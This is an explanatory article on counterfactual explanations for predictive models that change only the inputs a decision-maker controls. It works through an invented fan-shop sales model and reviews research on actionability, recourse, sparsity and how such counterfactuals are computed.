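# Counterfactual explanations that change only the inputs a decision-maker controls

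## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what if only some inputs may change?

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs to a predictive model would have to differ for the model to give the desired output instead. The usual example is a bank that rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The explanation is that the bank would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. The applicant learns something exact about the decision without seeing the model's inner workings. This example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. Most later work on the subject builds on this article.

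People cannot change many of the inputs that affect a decision. A loan applicant may be able to raise their income but cannot get younger, and a shopkeeper cannot control the weather. A narrower kind of counterfactual explanation therefore changes only chosen inputs and holds the rest fixed.

### The nearest input with the wanted output

A predictive model is a function $f$ that takes a list of inputs $x$ and returns an output $f(x)$, which may be a number (such as expected sales) or a label (such as "approve" or "refuse"). Here $f$ can be a one-line formula or a neural network with millions of weights, as long as someone can give it inputs and read the output.

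Take an invented shop that sells electric fans. Its model predicts how many it will sell in a week:

$$f(u, v, w) = 100 + 6u + 4v + 3w$$

Here $u$ is a price cut in dollars, $v$ is extra advertising in thousands of dollars, and $w$ is how many degrees warmer the week is than forecast. All three are zero at the regular price, with no extra advertising and the weather as forecast. These values are the factual input, the actual input from which we measure every change. The model's prediction for them is 100 fans, and the owner wants 120. Real sales models are more complicated, but a reader can check this one by hand.

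A great many combinations of price, advertising and weather give a prediction of 120. A counterfactual explanation picks the one nearest to the factual input:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \in Y$$

The symbol $x'$ stands for any candidate input, $d$ for a measure of distance, and $Y$ for the outputs that would satisfy the person asking. In the loan case $Y$ holds the single label "approve", which is the form that Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, give in their review of the field. For a numerical prediction a range makes more sense. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, use one for insurance, where a policyholder wants a premium below some level and does not care about the exact figure. Wachter and colleagues themselves wrote the condition as a penalty,

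$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

with $y'$ the target and $\lambda$ a weight that the search raises until the prediction comes close enough to it.

Which counterfactual counts as nearest depends heavily on $d$. The fan shop's inputs come in dollars, thousands of dollars and degrees, so somebody has to decide how many degrees count as much as a dollar off the price. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their own median) and add up the results. A large change to an input that varies a lot can therefore still count as small. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) credits the same definition to the 2017 article but describes the quantity to minimise as a cost, meaning the effort and resources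 that the change would take in the real world. These two readings can treat the same change very differently. Temperatures swing widely from week to week, so a warm spell is a small change on the first reading, but no amount of effort or resources would let a shopkeeper bring one about.

The phrase "closest possible world", which Wachter and colleagues use for $x^{*}$, comes from David Lewis's 1973 philosophy of counterfactuals. It is debatable who introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) trace them to a 2014 article by Martens and Provost, who explained a document's classification by finding the words whose removal would change it. Wachter and colleagues knew of that work but thought its method would be hard to apply to other kinds of data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues disagree,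 and they extend it to such data. They define an explanation without using distance, as a set of inputs for which replacing all the values with preset ones, such as the population average, changes the decision, but replacing only some of them does not.

### How this differs from scoring the inputs

The best-known alternative is feature attribution, which splits a single prediction into a contribution from each input. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives each input a score, and the scores add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. These scores describe the prediction a person received without showing what change would produce a different one.

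The fan shop shows the difference between the two. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose that over past weeks the shop has on average cut the price by a dollar and spent an extra $500 on advertising, and that the forecasts have been right on average, so the average prediction is 108. This week's scores are −6 for the price, −2 for the advertising and 0 for the temperature, which bring the prediction down to 100. From these scores, the owner can see why this week's prediction is below average, but not how to raise it to 120. The owner might even take the zero for temperature to mean that weather has no effect on sales, although each extra degree adds three fans.

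With so simple a formula, the owner could work backwards from scores to weights, but in general nobody can. Fernández-Loría and colleagues built two small decision systems that show why. The first outputs "yes" if either of two conditions holds, and the second only if both do. A third input affects neither decision. When both conditions hold, SHAP gives each a score of one half in both systems. Yet reversing the first system's decision requires removing both conditions, while removing either one reverses the second's. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more broadly that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, a family of attribution methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, including when the task is to find a change that helps. Evaluating the model many times at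 other inputs can do better, and a counterfactual search consists mostly of such evaluations.

Attribution is still useful to someone who wants to know what lay behind a prediction, and some writers would say it suits that person better than a counterfactual explanation does. Verma and colleagues hold that counterfactual explanations do not explicitly answer "why?" and only suggest how to get the desired outcome. Fernández-Loría and colleagues take the opposite view, that the inputs whose change would reverse a decision are what caused the system to make it. Their claim is about what causes the computer system's decision, not about whether real customers would respond to a price cut as the fan model predicts.

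### Understanding, contesting, acting

Specifying what the explanation is for resolves part of that disagreement. Wachter and colleagues named three purposes for the person affected by an automated decision: to understand why the decision came out as it did, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result from the same model later. In the loan example, the applicant learns that income was decisive, can object if the bank had the wrong figure on file, and otherwise knows what income to reach before applying again.

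*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) found little support in European data-protection law for any of the three aims. It argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not oblige a company to explain an individual decision. The law has since moved towards supporting such explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell a person in her position how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, and that merely handing over the algorithm would not be intelligible enough. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the ruling's wording does not require the variation to be one the person could bring about.

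A counterfactual explanation can help someone understand or contest a decision even if it changes an input they can't change themselves. For example, in their first experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. For each of five students, they then searched for the smallest change to these inputs that would bring the prediction to the average. The search changed only the exam score for the three white students, but for the two black students it raised the exam score and changed their race to white.

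That result is strong grounds for a complaint, because it proves that the network's output for those two students depends on race. (A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that the output is independent of race, since it describes only one way the output could change.) But the result is useless as guidance. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a medical example in which a system warns a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack and explains that it would not have done so had he been a woman. The explanation may be true, but the patient cannot act on it. Fernandes Machado and Huang add that such a recommendation can do harm by holding people responsible for what they are.

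### Holding some inputs fixed

Wachter and colleagues saw that a counterfactual might rest on facts that the person cannot alter. Their remedy was to offer several different ones, presumably in the hope that at least one would be usable. Often one will be, but nothing in the method guarantees it. It is safer to put the limit into the search itself. Split the inputs into a set $M$ that may move and a set $H$ that stays at its factual values, and solve

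$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \in Y \;\text{ and }\; x'_j = x_j \text{ for every } j \in H$$

We can call the solution a restricted counterfactual. Like any counterfactual, it compares two situations in which some inputs differ and all the others stay constant, a condition the 2017 definition includes. The only change is that a person decides beforehand which inputs may differ, instead of leaving that choice to the search.

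Most papers file this under "actionability", and they write the condition in different ways:

- Verma and colleagues require $x'$ to lie in a set $\mathcal{A}$ of actionable alternatives. *ACE* (2025) spells that set out as the points at which the immutable inputs, those that cannot change at all, keep their values.
- *RealAC* (2025) attaches a 0 or a 1 to every input, with 1 for "leave alone", and lets the user reset the marks for each case.
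- Fernández-Loría and colleagues go through the cost. If changing a patient's gender is infinitely expensive, the search never selects it.
- Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, works with forecasts of quantities such as sales. The search there runs only over selected exogenous variables, meaning series such as advertising or temperature that feed the forecast but that the model does not itself predict. Kinjo's reason would be familiar to the fan shop: a marketer can usually set the advertising and can never set the weather.

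A restricted counterfactual can never be nearer than the unrestricted one, since the search has fewer points to choose from. There may also be no restricted counterfactual, if no change to the inputs in $M$ brings the output into $Y$. Someone refused a loan would then have no recourse, meaning no way to obtain the loan through their own changes.

Restricting which inputs may change is different from sparsity, which is about how few inputs a counterfactual changes. A sparse explanation is short and easy to grasp, and the distance that Wachter and colleagues chose tends to produce one. But a sparse counterfactual can still change an input that the decision-maker doesn't control. For example, a hot enough week would by itself bring the fan shop to 120. That counterfactual changes only the weather, which the owner can't control.

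### Correct, and poor advice

Suppose the owner runs the unrestricted search with a squared distance, which favours small changes spread over many inputs. The resulting counterfactual has a slightly lower price, slightly more advertising and a slightly warmer week.

This explanation is correct about the model. The formula returns 120 for the three new values, and no combination closer to the original inputs does so under the chosen distance. The explanation also helps the owner understand the prediction, because ordinary weather is part of why the prediction is 100.

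The explanation fails as advice because the owner cannot make the week warmer. Since $w$ counts degrees above the forecast, the owner would have to plan on the week being warmer than forecast. Dropping the weather and keeping the other two changes does not fix the advice, because the search chose the sizes of the price cut and the advertising budget on the assumption that warmth would supply some of the missing 20 fans. An owner who makes exactly those two changes, in a week that turns out as forecast, will have paid for a promotion that the model predicts will fall short of 120 fans.

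So the owner cannot fix an unrestricted counterfactual by deleting the changes that are out of reach. The search has to run again with $w$ held at zero. Changes in price and advertising must then close the whole gap of 20 fans, so at least one of them must be larger than in the first answer.

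## Which inputs count as controllable, and for whom?

The fan shop's inputs were easy to divide, because the owner sets the price and the advertising but can't control the weather. Other inputs are harder to classify. A loan applicant can influence their credit score but can't set it directly, and their age only increases, whatever they do. Researchers have proposed finer classes for such cases, but these overlap without quite matching, and most don't specify who would change the input.

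### An older distinction

The distinction between what a decision-maker can set and what they have to accept is much older than explainable AI. In operations research, the mathematical study of planning problems, analysts write the result of a decision as a function of controllable variables, such as order size, and uncontrollable ones, such as demand, then search over only the controllable ones. Zbigniew Raś and Alicja Wieczorkowska introduced a similar distinction to data mining in 2000 with "action rules". They divided the attributes in a company's customer records into stable ones, such as date of birth, and flexible ones, such as the interest rate on an account. An action rule states which flexible attributes to change so that customers move from a less profitable group to a more profitable one. The interest rate was flexible because the bank could change it, even though it described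 the customer.

Inverse classification, a separate line of work, uses a trained classifier to find the input changes that would make a desired label most likely. Some early methods put no limits on these changes. Lash, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *A budget-constrained inverse classification framework for smooth classifiers*, objected that such methods can advise a person to become 30 years younger. Chi and colleagues had already distinguished direct changes from their side effects, but they calculated the side effects only after the search, while Lash and colleagues included them in the search itself.

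In another early application, Tolomei and colleagues (2017) looked for changes to the adjustable features of an online advertisement that would make a classifier rate it as high quality instead of low. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For each tree, the method finds the smallest change that would bring the advertisement to each end point labelled high quality. A change that works for one tree may not reverse the whole forest's decision, so the method keeps the smallest one that does. This is a shortcut and may miss a smaller change. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) still uses it because it is fast and accepts extra constraints.

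Tolomei and Silvestri (2021), in *Generating actionable interpretations from ensembles of decision trees*, tested the approach on advertising, healthcare, spam filtering and handwritten digits. They report that the suggested changes help people interpret the forests' predictions. This is a weaker claim than saying that people can act on the changes, and few people would want to alter the pixels of a scanned digit.

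### Two ways of sorting inputs

Lash and colleagues illustrate their classes with a patient whose predicted risk of cardiovascular disease is 32%. Her age is *unchangeable*. Her diet is *directly changeable*, meaning that she can act on it at once. Her blood glucose is *indirectly changeable*: it shifts as a consequence of what she eats, but she cannot set it. With $U$ for the unchangeable inputs and $D$ for the directly changeable ones, their problem is

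$$\min_{x'_D} \; f\big(x_U,\; r(x'_D, x_U),\; x'_D\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in D} \Big( c_i^{+}(x'_i - x_i)_{+} + c_i^{-}(x'_i - x_i)_{-} \Big) \le B, \quad l_i \le x'_i \le u_i$$

Here $f$ is the predicted probability of disease, and $r$ is a second model that estimates the indirectly changeable inputs from the others. The sum adds up all increases, weighted by $c_i^{+}$ per unit, and all decreases, weighted by $c_i^{-}$ per unit, and $B$ is the largest total the patient will accept. The search sets values only for $D$. It finds the best output within that limit, whereas the restricted counterfactual was the smallest change that reaches a wanted output. For this patient, the search found changes that cut the predicted risk to 3%. Both risk figures are the classifier's predictions, not observed outcomes.

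In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) use a diagram of which variables influence which to sort inputs into three categories. Race is *immutable*. A credit score is *mutable but non-actionable* because the person can't change it directly, but it may change when their salary or savings change. A bank balance is *actionable*. They point out that the second category would be empty if inputs never affected one another, because an input could then change only if somebody changed it directly.

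| What the person can do | Lash and colleagues | Karimi and colleagues | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it | directly changeable | actionable | diet, bank balance |
| Move it only through other inputs | indirectly changeable | mutable but non-actionable | blood glucose, credit score |
| Neither | unchangeable | immutable | race |

The rows match less well than the table suggests. Lash and colleagues treat age as unchangeable because nobody can reduce it. Karimi and colleagues treat it as actionable but able only to increase. In their test on German credit data, an ordinary counterfactual search produced the advice that a 32-year-old man whom the model rated as risky should reapply at 38. Their own method, which accounts for how the inputs affect one another, produced the advice to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Calling age "actionable" makes some sense if it means that a borrower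 can choose to wait.

Weather does not fit well into either scheme. "Unchangeable" is an odd word for it because it changes all the time, but the fan shop's owner cannot affect it. It is clearer to call weather, credit scores and blood glucose *uncontrollable* and to keep *immutable* for inputs such as place of birth.

Karimi and colleagues require that if an input is immutable, everything that influences it in the diagram must stay fixed too, since changing those influences would alter it. If an analyst labels the credit score immutable when the applicant merely can't change it directly, salary and savings must also stay fixed. The explanation then can't suggest changing them, even though doing so could have helped the applicant.

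The word "control" can also confuse readers who move between papers. *Prophit* (Lash, Lin and Street, 2017) renamed the unchangeable inputs, which the person does not control, "control" features. The term comes from statistics, where a control is something the analyst holds constant. The paper renamed the changeable inputs "treatments".

### Limits on a controllable input

An input that can be changed may still be limited in the values it can take. The bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$ handle the simplest limits, including one-way changes. If an input can only rise, its lower bound is its present value, as Lash, Lin and colleagues note in *Generalized Inverse Classification* (2016). This covers age and completed years of schooling. The same paper lets the penalty grow with the square of the change, so one large change is penalized more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

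Other limits depend on more than one input, so no bound on a single input can express them. Karimi and colleagues give the examples of a person who cannot apply for credit while on a temporary visa and a patient who may have heart surgery only after medicine has brought their blood pressure under control.

Some inputs can change only in fixed steps. Suppose the fan shop's owner won't cut the price by more than $3, because beyond that every fan sells at a loss, and the local radio station sells advertising only in packages of $2,000. A $3 cut alone brings the prediction to 118. Another $500 of advertising would bring it to the target, but the owner can't buy so little. Instead, the owner can buy one package, which adds eight fans to the prediction, and cut the price by $2, which adds the other twelve. The owner still controls both price and advertising, but these limits change the explanation.

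Some limits express a judgement about what a person should do. One of Lash and colleagues' rules for setting bounds, "hard-line", can block a direction of change even where the classifier would predict a better outcome from it. They recommend the rule when experts know which directions are beneficial. Limits on what the patient can do and limits based on what an expert thinks she should do then enter the search in the same form, so a reader of the result could not tell them apart.

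### Control belongs to someone, for a time

All these classifications attach a label to an input. It would be more accurate to attach it to an input, an agent and a period of time together:

$$M(a, T) = \{\, i : \text{agent } a \text{ can set } x_i \text{ directly within time } T \,\}$$

A restricted counterfactual may change only the inputs in a set $M$. This set contains the inputs that a particular agent can change within a particular time, except any that someone has ruled out for other reasons. The notation $M$ omits the agent and the time.

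Whether an input belongs to $M$ depends on the agent and on the time. The price of a fan belongs to $M$ for the shop's owner but not for a customer, who must take it as given when planning a household budget. If the owner has printed the price in a summer catalogue and promised to honour it, the owner cannot change it until autumn.

A credit score is harder to classify because applicants can influence it but not control it directly. They cannot raise it by tomorrow, and even over a year they can expect to raise it only indirectly, by paying off debts. The agency that calculates the score can change it at once by correcting a wrong entry.

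Whether temperature is controllable depends on who is making the decision. Karimi and colleagues describe a team that wants a better rice harvest. The team can choose a paddy at a different altitude, where a site 100 metres higher might be one degree cooler, or build a greenhouse and set the temperature directly. The owner of the fan shop cannot change the temperature in the streets where customers live.

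A competitor directly controls its own price. The fan shop's owner can influence that price by cutting their own, since the competitor may match the cut. For the owner, the competitor's price therefore resembles an indirectly changeable input, though a less dependable one than blood glucose, because another person decides how to respond. The two owners could also agree on a price, which would give each some direct say over the other's, but competition law in most countries forbids this. Whether an action is proper to recommend therefore has to be decided separately from whether the agent can take it, and a definition of control covers only what the agent can do.

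People can marry and divorce, so marital status is not immutable, but a lender should not suggest doing either to get a loan. It is best to leave such an input out of the recommendations and to record that it was excluded because suggesting a change would be improper, not because the applicant could not make one. The explanation should still show any effect the input had on the decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that explanations built around easy changes might conceal that a decision depended largely on a characteristic like race. Worse, they might persuade the applicant that the outcome had been under their control.

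Sometimes only the decision-maker can make the change that would have altered the outcome. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) models a simple hiring system in which a recruiter prefers a certain professional background and gender, and an applicant gets an offer if both match. It defines a requirement called internal counterfactual explainability: after every refusal, the applicant must know of some combination of their own attributes that would have brought an offer. In a second version of the system, the applicant cannot qualify in accounting. When the recruiter wants an accountant, no change open to the applicant would help, so the system no longer meets the requirement. The applicant would still have received an offer if the recruiter had wanted the applicant's own background, but only the recruiter can change that preference. The paper's weaker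 requirement, general counterfactual explainability, accepts this kind of explanation.

They also specify separately for each agent which alternatives are close enough to consider. In one version, the recruiter considers alternatives in which the applicant's gender is different, but the applicant does not. Although both see the same facts, only the recruiter can always explain a refusal by some change in the applicant's attributes. This strongly supports treating control as relative to an agent, because the two verdicts differ only in which alternatives each agent may consider.

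### Inputs are not actions

Even if an analyst has correctly named the agent, the period and the limits, the person may still not know what to do. Someone told to raise their income could look for another job, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and Barocas and colleagues show that this choice can determine whether the advice works. In their example, a lender's model uses only income and length of employment. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job earns more, but their length of employment resets to zero, so they may be rejected again. An applicant who waits for a raise may qualify with a smaller increase in income than the explanation specified, because their length of employment has grown in the meantime.

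Counterfactual explanations are usually brief, which makes this worse. If the lender mentions income and debt but not length of employment, the applicant has no reason to suspect that changing jobs is risky. The nearest counterfactual is also not always the easiest to achieve. Suppose the applicant could qualify with $5,000 more income or with six more months in the job. If getting the raise takes six months of gruelling work, waiting is better, unless they need the money now. Two lenders who scale their inputs by their own data could also disagree about which change is smaller. One might treat a year of employment as equal to $5,000 of income, and the other might treat it as equal to $10,000.

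Replacing distance with a measure of how hard each change is to make would help, but the difficulty differs from person to person and the lender doesn't know it. A new job may not be an option for somebody who is ill, has a new baby or plans to go back to college. The lender can guess, and so decide for the applicant what is good for them, or it can collect intrusive data about the applicant's health and family. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, because an explanation meant to give people more control over their lives requires the lender to make assumptions about those lives or intrude on them. They add that whoever makes these choices can put their own interests first. For example, a lender could explain how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate that earns it the most.

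These objections are strong against lenders and employers but weaker elsewhere. The fan shop's owner both runs the model and acts on the result, so nobody has to guess at the owner's circumstances and nobody profits from misleading the owner. The remaining problem is that the same change to an input can stand for different actions. "Cut the price by $2" could mean relabelling every fan or printing a coupon that half the customers don't use, and the formula uses the same symbol for both.

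### Asking people, and describing actions

One way to decide which inputs count as controllable is to ask the person. Lash and colleagues let the patient, an expert or both together set the costs and the budget. *CARE* (2021) builds recourse in layers. The lower layers keep a counterfactual close to real data, and the upper layers account for relations between inputs and for the user's constraints and preferences. Its experiments compared methods computationally and left a user study for future work. Others propose letting people explore the model themselves, and Barocas and colleagues mention that Credit Karma, a consumer-finance company, already ran a credit-score simulator of this kind.

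Asking people about their constraints removes some of the guesswork, but they may be unable to list every constraint before they see a concrete suggestion. Each new suggestion also reveals more about the model, so a determined user could eventually reconstruct it. Barocas and colleagues expect firms that fear copying or gaming to limit the tools that provide these suggestions. Where a firm has to choose on a person's behalf, they propose exploring a legal duty to act in that person's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

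Another reply is to describe actions instead of inputs. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) argues that an actionable explanation should give people some guidance on how to act. Naggita, Walter and Blum (2025) show how to compute such guidance in *Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces*. They call ordinary counterfactual explanations "low-level", such as advice to go from four years of coding experience to five or more, which gives a precise target without explaining how to reach it. They propose three alternatives, all built from a list of real-world actions.

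In the "high-level discrete" form, each action $j$ has a cost $c_j$ and satisfies some of the model's requirements. The search looks for the cheapest set of actions that together satisfy every requirement the person still lacks:

$$\min_{z} \sum_j c_j z_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \,:\, j \text{ satisfies } k} z_j \ge 1 \;\text{ for every missing requirement } k, \qquad z_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

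Here $z_j$ is 1 if the person should take action $j$ and 0 if not. This is the weighted set cover problem. A single action can satisfy several requirements at once, which advice given input by input cannot show.

The "high-level continuous" form searches for the lowest-cost combination of actions that changes a linear classifier's decision, where each action adds fixed amounts to several inputs. The fan shop's model is also linear, so the same approach applies. If a "weekend sale" consists of a $2 price cut and $1,000 of leaflets, and a "poster campaign" costs another $1,000 in advertising, the sale adds 16 fans to the prediction and the posters add four. The owner is advised to "hold a weekend sale and put up posters", which raises the prediction to 120 and which the shop's staff can carry out.

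According to *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), the remaining form uses one name for all the necessary changes without specifying what happens to each input. This keeps the instructions simple, but it is poorly suited to someone who wants to check or contest the decision, because they can't see which inputs mattered.

Naggita and colleagues compared these forms with low-level explanations on public health and nutrition data and on synthetic data, and found that the new forms had various advantages. Their approach addresses the complaint about inputs and actions better than the one about guessing. Somebody still has to list the actions and state how much effort or money each takes and what it changes. Naggita and colleagues partly avoid this by training a neural network on past cases paired with their best explanations,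 including in settings where the actions and their effects are unknown, but they still need a source for those cases. Barocas and colleagues suggest using records of what earlier applicants did before they succeeded. Such records would replace some guesses with facts, but they would describe people who had the means to succeed, and the next applicant may not be able to take the same actions.

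## How is a counterfactual that changes only chosen inputs computed?

For the fan shop, a few lines of algebra are enough. The prediction has to rise by 20 fans, from 100 to 120, and all three inputs start at zero, so the task is to find the smallest changes that satisfy

$$6u + 4v + 3w = 20$$

Let the smallest changes be those with the least sum of squares, $u^2 + v^2 + w^2$. This treats a dollar off the price, a thousand dollars of advertising and one degree of warmth as equally large, which is arbitrary but keeps the arithmetic short. Suppose also that the owner can cut the price by any amount and buy any amount of advertising.

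At the minimum, no small trade between two inputs can reduce the sum of squares. Adding $\epsilon/6$ to the price cut and subtracting $\epsilon/4$ from the advertising leaves the prediction unchanged and changes the sum by about $2\epsilon(u/6 - v/4)$. Unless the bracket is zero, some small trade makes the sum smaller, so $u/6 = v/4$. The same argument gives $v/4 = w/3$. Each change is therefore proportional to its input's weight in the formula, so $(u, v, w) = k\,(6, 4, 3)$ for some number $k$. Putting this into the equation gives $61k = 20$, so $k$ is about 0.328.

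The table shows this answer and three others. Distance is the square root of the sum of squares.

| Search | Price cut (dollars) | Advertising (thousands) | Warmth (degrees) | Distance | Predicted sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs free | 1.97 | 1.31 | 0.98 | 2.56 | 120 |
| Same answer, warmth deleted | 1.97 | 1.31 | 0 | 2.36 | 117 |
| Price and advertising free | 2.31 | 1.54 | 0 | 2.77 | 120 |
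| Only advertising free | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 120 |

Crossing out the weather, as in the second row, loses the three fan sales expected from the warm week. Searching again makes up those three sales through changes to both price and advertising.

For a linear model with squared distance, there is also a formula for how much a restriction costs. If $M$ is the set of inputs that may move and $a_i$ is the weight of input $i$, the distance is

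$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in M} a_i^2}}$$

Taking an input out of $M$ removes a positive term from the sum, so the distance grows, unless the input had no effect on the prediction, in which case the distance stays the same. Holding the temperature fixed adds only 8% to the distance because temperature has the smallest weight of the three inputs. Holding the price fixed as well nearly doubles the original distance.

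### Why scaling up the remaining changes is not enough

In both answers that change price and advertising together, the price falls by $1.50 for every thousand dollars of added advertising. The owner could therefore have skipped the second search and scaled up the two remaining changes until the prediction reached 120. This shortcut works because the model is linear, the distance is squared and neither input has a limit. In general, a new constraint can change which inputs move as well as how far.

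*CERTIFAI* (2019) presents a method for generating counterfactuals and applies it to people whom a model rated at high risk of diabetes. For one of them, the unconstrained search changed only body-mass index, lowering it to 10.1, which is not feasible. Deleting that change and scaling up the others would not work here, because there were no others. Once the user supplied ranges for the inputs, the search left body-mass index alone and lowered blood glucose by 34 instead. This change was larger but more realistic, although a patient can lower their glucose only indirectly. For a second person, the unconstrained search suggested a different age.

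Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, found similar switches with another kind of constraint. Their search chooses a vector of changes $\delta$ and multiplies it by a correlation matrix $\tilde\Sigma$, so the counterfactual is $x + \tilde\Sigma\delta$ instead of $x + \delta$. Changing one input then also shifts the inputs correlated with it. In an example with iris flowers, the ordinary search lowered the first of four standardised measurements by 1.53, while the search with correlations lowered the fourth by 1.37. Across three datasets the two searches mostly changed the same inputs, but on breast-cancer data they differed by two inputs on average. As Artelt and Hammer acknowledge, a correlation doesn't establish that changing one input would change the other.

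### Keeping an input still during a search

For a formula as short as the fan shop's, we can hold the weather fixed by dropping $w$ from the unknowns. For many common models, Artelt and Hammer showed in earlier work how to turn the search into a convex program, which standard software can solve efficiently. Fixing an input adds only a linear equation, so the program stays convex. Integer programming can handle inputs that change in discrete steps.

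For neural networks, the usual search starts at the factual input values and changes them in small steps. Each step follows the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each input. There are several ways to keep an input fixed.

A *gradient mask* multiplies each input's entry in the gradient by 1 if the input may change and by 0 if it may not. If the fan shop's loss is the squared shortfall, $(120 - f)^2$, its gradient at the start is $(-240, -160, -120)$. The mask turns this into $(-240, -160, 0)$, so the temperature stays fixed throughout the search. With a step size of 0.005, the first step gives a price cut of 1.2 and advertising of 0.8, which raises the prediction to 110.4. The second step raises the prediction to about 115.4. Each step removes 52% of the remaining shortfall, and the search converges to the restricted answer, (2.31, 1.54).

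*Projection* lets the search take its step and then puts every input back inside its permitted range:

$$x'_i \leftarrow \min\big(u_i,\; \max(l_i,\; x'_i)\big)$$

Here $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest values allowed for input $i$. Setting both to the factual value freezes the input, while setting them apart lets it move within limits, which a mask cannot do. *Applying Counterfactual Explanations and Multivariate Forecasting to Medical Prediction Tasks* (Meyer, 2025) uses this rule after every step to keep suggested treatments within clinically plausible ranges. If the search resets the temperature after each step, later steps can make up the lost sales through price and advertising, whereas resetting it only at the end is the same as crossing out the weather change in the finished counterfactual.

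*High change penalties* discourage a change without forbidding it. Suppose the search minimises $u^2 + v^2 + 100w^2$. Each change is then proportional to the input's weight divided by its penalty, and the answer is (2.30, 1.54, 0.01). The temperature still changes by a hundredth of a degree, which is harmless. The bigger problem appears when the controllable inputs can't reach the target. Suppose the owner has no money for advertising and refuses to cut the price by more than $3. A masked search stops at 118, so the owner can see that it failed. A search with a high but finite penalty on temperature reports a prediction of 120, but gets there by raising the temperature two-thirds of a degree.

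Large penalties are better suited to changes that are possible but unwelcome, such as reprinting a catalogue. *Glacier* (Wang, Samsten and colleagues, 2024) uses soft constraints like these to discourage changes to some segments of a time series when explaining how a model classified it. Meyer adds a penalty for changing a treatment at times when a person would not normally eat, exercise or take medication. In both cases, the search can still make a discouraged change if the gain is large enough.

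### Few changes and controllable changes

The methods above decide which inputs may change. Sparsity methods limit how many change, and the two kinds of limit are easy to confuse because they can use the same equations. Give each input a switch $c_i$, which is 0 or 1, and require

$$x_i(1 - c_i) - Lc_i \;\le\; x'_i \;\le\; x_i(1 - c_i) + Lc_i$$

where $L$ is a very large number. If $c_i = 0$, both sides equal $x_i$ and the input can't move. If $c_i = 1$, it can move almost anywhere. To make an explanation sparse, an analyst adds $\sum_i c_i \le N$ and lets the search decide which $N$ switches to turn on. To respect control, the analyst sets $c_i = 0$ for every uncontrollable input before the search begins.

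You, Bian and Cao (2024), in *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations*, use the sparse version. Solving it exactly is hard, so their method, COLA (short for "counterfactuals with limited actions"), starts from counterfactuals that some other method has already found and removes changes that contribute little. It works on a group of cases at once:

1. Any existing method produces counterfactuals for the group.
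2. COLA matches the factual cases to these counterfactuals so that the total squared distance between matched cases is as small as possible. This is an optimal-transport problem.
3. It computes a Shapley value, the kind of score that SHAP uses, for every input of every case. The matched counterfactuals serve as the comparison.
4. It draws a fixed number of entries at random, favouring those with large scores.
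5. It copies the counterfactual values into those entries and leaves everything else at its factual value.

Lei You and colleagues tested COLA with four datasets, 12 types of model and five ways of generating the original counterfactuals. It achieved the full effect of the originals with 26–45% of their changes. On German credit data, it changed about three of the nine inputs per case. To achieve 80% of the effect, it needed 13–25% of the original changes.

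COLA deletes changes after a search, which is what failed in the fan shop. It can succeed because many methods produce counterfactuals with changes that the prediction doesn't need. The fan shop's first answer needed all three of its changes to bring the prediction to exactly 120. You et al. also prove that their shortened counterfactual is never farther from the factual input than the matched one it came from. This is true of any deletion, including the owner's, which reduced the distance from 2.56 to 2.36 by crossing out the weather. Being closer to the factual input doesn't guarantee that the prediction still reaches the target.

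A high score also doesn't mean that anyone can change the input. If the original counterfactual relied mostly on a heatwave, COLA would probably keep the heatwave. You and colleagues warn against treating their method's results as permission to change attributes such as age or race, and say their implementation supports masks for immutable features. To limit both which inputs change and how many, it is safer to apply the mask when generating the original counterfactual and remove unnecessary changes afterwards. COLA copies its values from the original, so if the mask were applied only in the fourth step, the remaining changes would keep sizes chosen on the assumption that the blocked inputs would change too.

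### Forecasts that feed on earlier forecasts

The fan shop's formula predicts a single week from that week's inputs. A real sales forecast usually depends on previous weeks too. An advertisement may bring in customers next week, and their purchases then raise the forecast for the week after. A counterfactual for such a forecast therefore has to specify when each input should change as well as by how much.

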